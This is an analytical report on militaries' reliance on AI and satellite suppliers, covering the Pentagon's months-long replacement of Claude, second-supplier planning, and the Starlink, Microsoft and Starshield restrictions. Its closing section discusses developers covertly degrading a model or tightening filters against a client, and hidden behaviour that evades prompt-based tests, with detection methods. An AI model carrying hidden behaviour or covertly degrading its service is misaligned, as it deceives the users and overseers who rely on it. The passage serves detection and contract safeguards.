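Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order of 26 March, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, opened a case on 2 April, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in Washington. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

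Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats Congress had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 Act stays in force until a court decides otherwise. Lin's order wouldn't make the Pentagon use Claude anyway, since it leaves the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

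## How long it takes to replace a supplier

By the time the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September 2026, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models. The move took about seven months and is the best evidence so far of how long an armed force needs to replace an AI developer. Early predictions ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because people were measuring different things.

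### What has to change besides the model

Swapping the model itself is simple, according to a source close to Palantir quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The client needs a copy of the new model and a machine that can run it. Changing everything built around the old model takes longer.

Other software depends on the format of the model's answers. If the old model dated a report "4 March" and the new one writes "03/04", a program that expects the day first will file the report under 3 April. People may not notice the mistake until an analyst can't find the report.

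Engineers also tune their instructions to one model, trying different wordings until it does the task reliably. A new model may respond differently to the same words. The client can reuse its test tasks if it owns them. But tasks collected from Claude's past errors test for those errors, so the client also needs new tasks.

The new model then needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that approval could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

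Users have to change their habits too. After months of using Claude, they knew which requests it handled badly and which answers they needed to check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users have the most to relearn, because they built the most customised ways of working.

A client can do some of this work in parallel, for example by rewriting instructions while security staff review the model. Replacement then takes less time than all the steps added together, but at least as long as the slowest step.

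### The engineers and what they know

Suppliers of military AI often send engineers to work alongside the client's staff. OpenAI's classified agreement, for instance, provides for engineers with security clearances. Such engineers usually install the model, connect it to the client's data, write its instructions, find out why it gave a wrong answer and train users. The published military contracts are too redacted to show how many engineers the Pentagon pays for, or what they must hand over when they leave.

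Much of what these engineers know never gets written down. One of them may have told the model to ignore a column in a sensor report because a particular unit always fills it in wrongly. A new team that doesn't know the reason might think the instruction is a mistake, delete it, and then spend weeks looking for the source of the errors.

New engineers and their company also need security clearances. Anthropic's company clearance took 18 months of vetting. A client that starts with an uncleared supplier could spend longer on vetting than on all the technical work.

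The client can reduce the loss by owning the instructions, the connecting software and the test tasks, and by requiring a hand-over period. Hegseth's February announcement gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), and Amodei had offered to help. But a hand-over clause is least reliable when the supplier has become hostile or its government has forbidden it to help. A client is safer if its own staff have done part of the work from the start, though it has to pay them every year.

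### Claude's place in Maven

The military used Claude mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns, according to a source cited in CBS News's *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. When the ban began, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

Most of this use went through Palantir's Maven Smart System, including work on targets in the war with Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how many they would have struck without Claude.

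According to the same Reuters report, Maven also used many instructions and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

### The 180-day order

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Any office that requested one had to submit a plan to limit the risk. Commanders were to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. Contractors had to certify their compliance by the same deadline.

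Davies issued a second memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. Judge Lin had issued her preliminary order against the government a week earlier, which may explain both the new memo and the change in wording.

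Each level of the organisation then added a delay. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue an order of less than a page. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Even finding them was hard, because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude.

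In August the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove Anthropic's products for now. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary in a New York Times article, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). But some contractors had already moved much faster than the order required. Capital Brief reported that ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude in their defence work within days of the ban.

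Most of the documented harm inside the Pentagon is lost work. One official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement. The Pentagon might therefore have needed less than seven months if everyone had believed the ban would last.

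### How far removal had got

In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

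By mid-August, officials told The New York Times that close to 100% of the systems that had used the classified version of Claude had replaced it, and that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether. On 10 September, Emil Michael put the figure at about 90% and said Maven had switched "months ago", Vincent reported. The percentages may measure different things, such as the number of systems and the amount of work.

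Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar had an interest in saying so, since Palantir had carried out much of the change.

One large exception, at least, was Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws. In August the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using it on an "experimental" basis. The agency's senior officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency had no equivalent model to switch to, so it could only wait for a rival to build one or keep using the supplier that Hegseth had banned.

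Maven users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though in March a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael led the break with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is plausible. In February a senior official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the best models gain about 7 points on its index in six months, so a rival's summer release could easily beat the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had.

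A client that takes six months to change AI developers may end up with a better model, whereas a replacement aircraft cable is at best as good as the old one.

### Why the Pentagon avoided a gap

The Pentagon kept using Claude, even in a war, while it prepared the alternatives. It could do this because it had chosen to end the relationship and because Anthropic couldn't access the models already on classified networks. If Claude had run on Anthropic's own servers and Anthropic had withdrawn it in February, analysts would have had to work without it for months. The case is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to replace a supplier, but it provides very little evidence of how a force copes between losing a system and replacing it.

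If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had changed models by about July, four or five months after the ban. That fits the forecast of three months or longer in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) much better than Saunders' 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon could hurry because it approves software for its own networks, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all want it as a client. A small foreign force might wait longer for a contract and for engineers with security clearances.

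Palantir's continued presence probably helped even more, because the people who understood Maven's connections to other software worked there. Losing Palantir itself would be much worse, because Maven has absorbed so many older systems. The Pentagon has shown it can replace a model inside a platform within months, but it hasn't tried to replace the platform.

Most of the delay also seems to come from adding a new supplier, because an existing supplier's new versions can arrive quickly. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil. Four days leaves little time for testing, so the comparison overstates the existing supplier's advantage, but the difference is still very large.

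### Designing for replacement

A client can shorten replacement time by deciding in advance how a system's parts fit together. The US Air Force is trying this with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It owns a shared software architecture that separates mission software, which decides where to go and what to do, from the software that keeps the aircraft flying. Any company that follows the published interfaces can offer mission software without building an aircraft.

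In February 2026 General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A prototype with mission software from Collins Aerospace. The Air Force paired Anduril's competing YFQ-44A with software from Shield AI. These pairings are good evidence that an aircraft's maker doesn't have to supply its mission software, but weaker evidence of how quickly a supplier can be replaced, because the Air Force would still have to test each new combination for safety and combat use before relying on it.

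The Air Force says it has applied the same idea to the F-47, the crewed fighter that Boeing is developing. General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, told senators in May 2025 that the service has "more ownership of the tech base" than it had with the F-35. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had called the F-35 arrangement "acquisition malpractice" that created "a perpetual monopoly". Allvin said that the service owns the F-47's mission systems and that other companies "can come in and play". A government reference architecture guides the aircraft's design, production and sustainment (Losey, 2025, *Allvin*).

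The claim about the F-47 is untested, since nobody has yet had to change a supplier on an aircraft in service. Even if it proves true, power would mainly shift from Boeing to the US government. A foreign buyer would gain only if the US government shared the architecture and the right to change the software, on terms like those Israel has for its F-35s.

Wei and Shu propose something similar for AI models that support commanders. The buyer would convert every model's answers into one common format before other software used them, which would prevent the date problem described above. The buyer would also own the software that decides which model gets each request, and would keep its rules on escalation and approval outside the supplier's instructions. Wei and Shu want buyers to ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

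A common format can't make two models equally good, though. Both may return a correctly formatted list of ten threats, but the threats may differ. A common format also discourages the client from using features that only one developer offers, which can be the reason for choosing that developer. Wei and Shu give no cost figures, so it is hard to say when the extra independence is worth losing those features.

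### Open-weight models as a fallback

A client can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Nobody can withdraw the copy once the client has downloaded it. The client can get it through security approval, write instructions for it and train staff on it long before a cut-off.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. American experts cited by The New York Times put China's most advanced models perhaps six months or less behind the American ones. The lag for open-weight models could be longer, because a company may not release its best model. A model six months behind is about as useful as a copy of the best model that has gone six months without updates. That is good enough for most translation but perhaps not for network defence.

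An American force would probably reject a Chinese model, because behaviour that a developer has hidden is hard to find with prompts alone. It could use an American open-weight model instead and accept a longer lag. European forces might judge the risk differently. The New York Times notes that a threat from Washington to cut off foreign access could drive Europeans towards Chinese models.

An open-weight model does not come with support engineers, so a client that wants them has to hire them. The model also needs chips to run on, and a client whose only computers are in an American company's cloud may lose this fallback along with its main model.

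### Three set-ups compared

Suppose a headquarters uses a model to sort intelligence reports. Judging by the Pentagon's experience, bringing in a new supplier would take about six months. Suppose also, for illustration, that a frozen model stays good enough for the task for 12 months, and that switching to a second supplier takes a week if it is already connected, approved and familiar to staff.

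| Set-up | Endurance | Replacement time | Time without the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by one supplier | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Weights held by the client, one supplier | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Two hosted suppliers kept ready | None | 1 week | 1 week |

The result depends heavily on the task. If the headquarters defends computer networks and a frozen model is useful for only three months, a client with its own weights faces a three-month gap. If approving a new supplier takes 18 months, as Saunders warned it might, the gap grows to 15 months. A client with a second supplier ready still loses only a week.

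A second supplier must also have enough capacity. If the headquarters sorts 100,000 reports a day and the second contract covers 40,000, someone has to choose which 60,000 to leave out until the supplier adds machines. After the switch, the client has only one supplier and needs about six months to prepare another, so a second cut-off in that period would do far more harm than the first.

### What a second supplier costs

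Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer may fall behind. A second supplier protects against both that risk and a cut-off. Lockheed Martin, which says it does not rely on a single language model for any part of its work, expected "minimal impacts" from the ban.

The client pays for this protection even in years when it doesn't need it. It must have a second contract, a second group of cleared engineers and a second set of instructions. If it runs both models itself, a second trillion-parameter model takes another eight H200 chips. Testing also doubles. Marking 10,000 answers takes one person-month, so a second supplier that releases four versions a year adds four person-months of marking a year for each 10,000-answer set of tests.

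The client also has to give the second supplier real work. If the client sends it no requests for a year, staff forget how to use its model, and connections stop working as other software changes. Sending it a tenth of the daily requests would reveal such problems early, though for some tasks that means deliberately using the weaker model.

In the earlier hold-up example, a supplier could demand up to 500, of which 400 came from the client's fear of six months without the capability and 100 from the cost of switching. A second supplier removes nearly all of the 400 and part of the 100. If it costs 60 a year, whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the first supplier is to make such a demand.

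### When both suppliers fail together

Two suppliers give much less protection if the same event can stop both. Suppose each has a 5% chance of stopping in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that each supplier's 5% includes a 2% chance of a government order that stops both. The chance of losing both rises to about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. (These percentages are illustrative too.)

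In June 2026, an order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. A similar order could just as easily cover every American developer. Two developers may also run their models in the same cloud or reach users through the same platform. If Maven failed, its users would lose access to both ChatGPT and Grok through it. An enemy that jams the link to a data centre cuts off every model running there.

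Several developers may also refuse the same use. Only Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February, so the Pentagon could turn to others. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, their contracts would have been little help for the disputed uses.

A client should therefore choose a second supplier partly by how unlikely it is to fail for the same reasons as the first. Two American developers in separate clouds may be different enough for the Pentagon, since the US government is unlikely to cut off its own forces. A Belgian force that already uses one American model would probably get more protection from adding a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own computers than from a second American subscription.

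## Whether a supplier would use its power, and on whose orders

Even a very exposed client is harmed only if someone restricts its support. Since 2022, armed forces that relied on American technology companies have faced restrictions in at least three cases. Elon Musk personally made the decision in the first, and Microsoft's management did in the second. In the third, the order probably came from the US government, which denies giving it.

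### Starlink in autumn 2022

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink within months of the Russian invasion. In September 2022 it sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had secretly told his engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in "a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account.

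The earlier version was still circulating in August 2026, when a Financial Times article in The Irish Times described Musk as having cut off Ukrainian forces during an operation around Crimea. Declining to extend a service is milder than withdrawing one, which matters for judging Musk, but the drones failed either way. The Ukrainians had also wrongly believed they had coverage when they planned the attack.

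In July 2025, Reuters reported a clearer case of withdrawal. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, the shutdown delayed the Ukrainians but didn't stop them from retaking Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

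Musk has said that he would have switched on the coverage near Crimea if the president had told him to. So by his account, the decision was his, but the president could have overruled him.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

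Microsoft said that it had not looked at the unit's data and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. A review it published in May had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking the company's terms. As the cloud operator, Microsoft had the technical means to stop its client, but it didn't know it had a reason to until journalists reported one.

The decision seems to have done the unit little harm. The Guardian reported that the data had left Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft took about seven weeks to act, which gave the unit plenty of warning. The company also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

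Microsoft was also under pressure from employees and investors. Cutting off part of one unit's service cost it little revenue and may have improved its standing with both groups. As noted earlier, some customers may also approve when a company refuses military work.

### The Starshield limits of October 2026

Starshield is the military version of Starlink and uses the same satellites. The Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications, but they use Starshield to steer interceptor drones, which ram Russian attack drones, and to strike targets up to about 200 kilometres behind the front (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

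Ukraine's fast drones had no easy substitute for Starshield. Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight commentator quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), said that ordinary Starlink had stopped working on drones flying faster than 160 km/h in 2025, while Starshield kept working at those speeds until 13 October.

Ukraine's armed forces began losing Starlink connections on the night of 13 to 14 October and had received no warning. According to the timeline in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026), moving terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One corps lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and cancelled some missions. Ukraine told CBS News that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell (*Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*,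 2026). A commander of medium-range strikes said, "All operations are on hold." By 15 October, terminals were working in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h.

A speed cap leaves most of the service intact, and its effect depends heavily on the task. It would not affect a dish on a headquarters roof. But Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 km/h, and an interceptor that has to stay below 160 km/h falls 4 kilometres further behind every minute. The interceptor can't catch such a drone from behind, so it has to be waiting in the drone's path.

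The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, Andrii Biletskyi, said that the October changes affected military operations only briefly and hurt civilians more. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that jet-powered drones were getting through to electrical substations because interceptors lost their connection. The cap can't account for all of that damage, because more drones would have got through even without the cap. Ukraine's prime minister said in mid-November that Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, twelve times as many as in August.

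### Who gave the order

Relations between Kyiv and Washington had been worsening for days. President Trump blamed high fuel prices partly on Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries, and his party faced midterm elections in November. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by the continuing strikes. On 13 October Zelensky said in an interview that the administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended, and the links failed that night.

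| Who | Account of the October limits |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limit on Starshield |
| Two US officials and a Western official, all anonymous | Pentagon leaders received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to be slowed |
| A senior US official | Trump never made such a request |
| The White House | A "technical malfunction" |
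| Marco Rubio, the secretary of state | Nobody in the White House ordered it, and Ukraine has no access to Starshield |
| A senior source quoted by The Telegraph | Musk and Trump "were both in it" |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Musk described who has the authority to set limits but didn't say who used it. The denial on Trump's behalf covers only Trump. The White House didn't answer when reporters asked whether another official might have made the request, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A senior Ukrainian official also said that Kyiv called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and was told that the White House had made the decision.

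Rubio contradicted the anonymous officials by calling the reports "categorically false", as quoted in UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026).

h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House blamed a malfunction. On the first night, terminals failed at many different speeds, which could well have been a fault, but the steady limit of exactly 100 miles per hour that followed looks more like a setting. When Ukraine took vehicles with Starshield terminals to other European countries, the terminals worked normally at speed, so the limit applied to a place and not to the equipment. Somebody could still have entered a rule for Ukraine by mistake.

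The limit may also have a commercial explanation. It matches the speed at which ordinary Starlink had already stopped working on drones, so SpaceX may have begun to treat the terminals as ordinary ones. Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, said Kyiv was discussing either an end to the cap or a switch to a more expensive package for aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026). Musk had also accused Kyiv of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and he said this "loophole" was now closed. But a company normally tells its customers when it changes its prices. A political order is the most likely explanation, given the three officials' accounts and the timing, though nobody has proved it.

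Three weeks later, Denys Sienik, who heads Ukraine's embassy in Washington, said that Kyiv had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, but "nobody provided answers" (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). He also said that Ukraine's contract with the US government for Starshield runs until the middle of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Rubio's claim that Ukraine has no access.

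### From the October recovery to December

After the limits had lasted ten days, Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that drones had again flown at nearly 400 km/h. This was the first sign that the limits were easing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Speed of Starshield Satellite Network Is Improving* (2026).

The speed cap was back within three weeks, Zoria (2026) reported on 12 November in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. Zelensky said the disruptions were "not random errors but systematic speed restrictions" (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). SpaceX denied restricting anything and blamed a technical issue. The midterm elections were over by then, so the wish for cheap fuel before the vote can't explain the cap's return, but Washington was also pressing Kyiv to accept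 a peace deal.

In early December, a senior NATO official said that the alliance still hadn't worked out who was deciding on the restrictions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). In Brussels on 2 December, Rubio said that he had checked Starlink the night before and it was working as it should, while Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that speed limits remained. Rubio added that the Starshield contracts weren't final and that the system wasn't operating in Ukraine, as h.ua's *США й Україна розійшлися в оцінці роботи Starlink* (2026) reported. On 6 December the Russian radio station Говорит Москва (*Владимир Зеленский заявил о слабости Украины без Starshield*, 2026) quoted Zelensky as telling the American channel Newsmax that the current restrictions made Ukraine weaker and that Washington understood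 this.

Rubio and Sybiha may both have been telling the truth. A stationary terminal works normally under a speed cap, so testing an ordinary connection from an office or a dugout would reveal no problem.

### Why a partial restriction is easier to deny

If Starshield had failed completely across Ukraine for ten days, SpaceX and the Pentagon would have had to explain it. A cap that spares most users lets both say that the service works, and leaves the units that lose their drones to convince everyone else, including their own allies, that something is wrong.

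A supplier that can deny responsibility for a cutoff risks less political retaliation, because a government needs to know whom to punish. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, warned Musk that his European customers were watching him. But if Sikorski blamed SpaceX for a cutoff, the company could blame the US government, which could blame a malfunction.

But denying that it imposed a restriction also gives a supplier less bargaining power, because a client that doesn't know who imposed a limit can't be sure what would end it. Ukraine could guess, since the United States had made its demand about refineries through other channels, but it still resumed its strikes on refineries on 15 October, the day after the links failed.

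The speed cap couldn't have directly prevented the refinery strikes, since SpaceX doesn't provide Starlink over Russian territory and Ukraine's long-range drones navigate without it. If the cap was a response to those strikes, it punished Ukraine by weakening its air defence. Whoever set the cap had practical control over how fast Ukraine's interceptors could fly while connected, but only leverage over Ukraine's choice of targets.

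### Clients that adjust in advance

A client may change its plans to avoid a restriction that nobody has imposed yet. For example, a defence minister might consult Washington before using the country's F-35s. This is often called anticipatory compliance.

Ukraine provides a possible example. At a meeting in July 2026, Zelensky asked Trump to help persuade Musk to allow Starlink on drones that would hit missile launchers inside Russia. Kyiv asked for a range of only 200 kilometres beyond the border because it believed a limit might win Musk over, according to people quoted by the Financial Times. Musk's expected reaction therefore shaped the request, although he had said nothing in the meeting. But Ukraine was asking for something new, and people who ask for favours usually keep them small, so the request isn't evidence that Ukraine gave up anything it could already do.

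The refinery strikes may be a better example. In October, after Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" that neither side confirmed agreeing to, several days passed without a recorded strike. The threat to stop sharing intelligence dates from around the same time. Kyiv could have paused because of the threat, because it wanted to see whether Russia would pause too, or because the next attack wasn't ready. Moscow disputes that there was a pause at all. Only the Ukrainian staff's records of operations it considered and dropped could settle the matter, and even those would omit ideas that officers never wrote down because they expected a refusal.

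Unit 8200 instead responded to the prospect of a restriction by moving its data. It could switch to another cloud in days, whereas Ukraine and its allies could not quickly replace Starlink. The longer a client would need to replace its supplier, the more reason it has to ask for less from that supplier rather than prepare to leave.

### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if the supplier would be better off carrying it out than backing down. The supplier's expected gain is the value of what it wants multiplied by the chance that the restriction will achieve it. It has to weigh this gain against the revenue it would lose from the client and from other clients, and any punishment by the client's state or its allies.

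Take the developer from the earlier example, which earns $20 billion a year, including $200 million from one foreign force. Suppose it wants a concession worth $500 million. The table compares a full cut-off with a slowdown that it denies, using invented but not absurd figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Full cut-off | Denied slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the client gives in | 30% | 15% |
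| Expected gain | 150 | 75 |
| Revenue lost from this client | 200 | 0 |
| Revenue lost from other customers | 99 (0.5% of them leave) | 20 (0.1% leave) |
| Expected punishment (a loss of 1,000) | 100 (10% chance) | 20 (2% chance) |
| Balance | −249 | +35 |

The threat of a full cut-off is a bluff here, and a client that knows these numbers can ignore it. The slowdown is worthwhile for the supplier even though it is half as likely to work, because the client keeps paying and hardly anyone else notices.

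The result depends on secrecy. If the client can prove that the slowdown was deliberate, the developer's losses could rise from 40 to the 399 of a full cut-off. The slowdown stops being worthwhile once the chance of proof exceeds about 10%, where the expected loss is roughly 76 (40 + 0.1 × 359). A client can therefore deter a quiet restriction with monitoring that catches it only some of the time.

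A supplier's refusal to help with something it objects to is much more credible than a threat to withdraw other help unless the client changes course, because the refusal gives the supplier what it wants even if the client never gives in. In 2022, Musk didn't want Starlink to guide a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, and his refusal achieved that at once, without any concession from Ukraine. Microsoft likewise stopped hosting what it objected to.

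Continuing a service can also put a supplier at risk. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect Russia of developing a weapon that would destroy Starlink satellites with clouds of shrapnel. This is unconfirmed, but if Musk believes it, he might see letting Ukraine use Starlink for strikes inside Russia as a risk to his whole network, for which no payment from Kyiv could compensate him. The company may therefore regard a refusal as ordinary caution, even if Kyiv sees it as political pressure.

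### When the home government decides

The table assumes that the company makes the decision and bears the losses. When a government orders a restriction, it gains any political concession that results, while the supplier loses the revenue. The government also faces political consequences. Republican Senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's part in the Starshield limits, and prominent Democrats wrote to Musk for an explanation. These consequences are real, but an administration can accept them for a goal that no company would think worth the lost revenue.

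In the example, obeying an open order to cut off the foreign force costs the supplier 399 in revenue and penalties, probably less if customers blame the government. If it refuses, it could lose government contracts or export licences, or be put on a blacklist. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows that an American administration will punish a supplier in such ways, and Anthropic obeyed within hours when it was ordered in June to cut foreigners off from its newest models. A foreign force should therefore take a threat from Washington more seriously than the same threat from the supplier.

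A home government can also protect its supplier from retaliation. After the October limits, the US ambassador to the European Union, Andrew Puzder, warned that European businesses could face "devastating" losses if Brussels restricted American companies such as SpaceX, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. warns of “devastating” fallout if Europe blocks Starlink* (2026). SpaceX also warned that the European plans could degrade Starlink's service in Ukraine. Europe's main means of punishing the supplier would thus have hurt Ukraine, the client it wanted to help. In terms of the table, both warnings lower the expected punishment, so the supplier would risk less by imposing another restriction.

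This protection works only for a supplier on good terms with its government. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against the administration, and a developer in that position could expect little help if a European state fined it. It might therefore be more careful with its foreign clients, but also less able to resist an order from its own government about them.

### Why AI makes restrictions harder to notice

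Ukrainian crews knew on the first night that their links had failed. Within days they had measured the speed at which the links failed and found that they didn't fail abroad. A force whose AI model has become slightly worse sees no such obvious failure, and an analyst who notices a mistake will usually attribute it to the model's normal errors.

An AI developer that blames a technical issue for degraded service may be telling the truth. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that bugs in its systems had degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Users had suspected that the company was deliberately saving on computing power, which it denied. The company itself had struggled to find the causes, partly because the symptoms varied so much from user to user. A client that suspected sabotage during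 those weeks would have been wrong, but in a future crisis a developer could use the same explanation to hide deliberate interference.

Ukraine's test abroad suggests one way to check a hosted model. The client could send the same tasks through its military account and through an ordinary commercial account that the developer can't link to it, then compare the results. It would need a large sample to rule out chance, as it does when comparing two versions of a model. The method doesn't work for a special government version, because both accounts must use the same model. Nor could any armed force send its secrets through a commercial account. The test would also probably miss behaviour that somebody has hidden, as other prompt-based tests would.

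There seems to be no public case of a developer secretly altering a model to work against a military client. The Pentagon had a strong motive to find one when it audited Anthropic's technology, but it didn't claim in court to have found one. This is modest evidence that developers don't do it, but armed forces have used these models for only a few years, mostly for office work, and a successful alteration wouldn't become public. On the reasoning above, secretly altering a model would also be too risky for most developers, because they could lose far more than one client's business if they were discovered.

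A more likely restriction would resemble the speed cap. A developer that runs filters around its model, as OpenAI does under its Pentagon agreement, can adjust how readily they block requests. If it made them slightly stricter for one foreign force, more requests about targets would fail, while translation and paperwork would continue as before. The developer could call the change a safety improvement, perhaps accurately, and its government could also ask for it. Google reportedly adjusts its safety settings at the US government's request for the Pentagon's own use, which shows that the mechanism exists, but not that anyone has used it against an ally.

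A foreign client would have even more trouble than Ukraine finding out who was responsible for a drop in quality. The developer, the cloud operator, the company whose platform connects the model to the client's data, and the US government could each have caused it, and each could truthfully say it didn't know what the others had done.

A contract can give the buyer a little protection. Sienik wants the next Starshield agreement to make clear the terms on which Ukraine can use the service. A client of an AI developer could ask for more, such as a list of who may order a restriction, advance notice of any change to filters or versions, and a log of those changes that its own staff can read. These terms would not stop a determined government from issuing a secret order, but a supplier with a duty to give notice would have to break its contract to conceal a change, and its lawyers and engineers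 would know about the breach.
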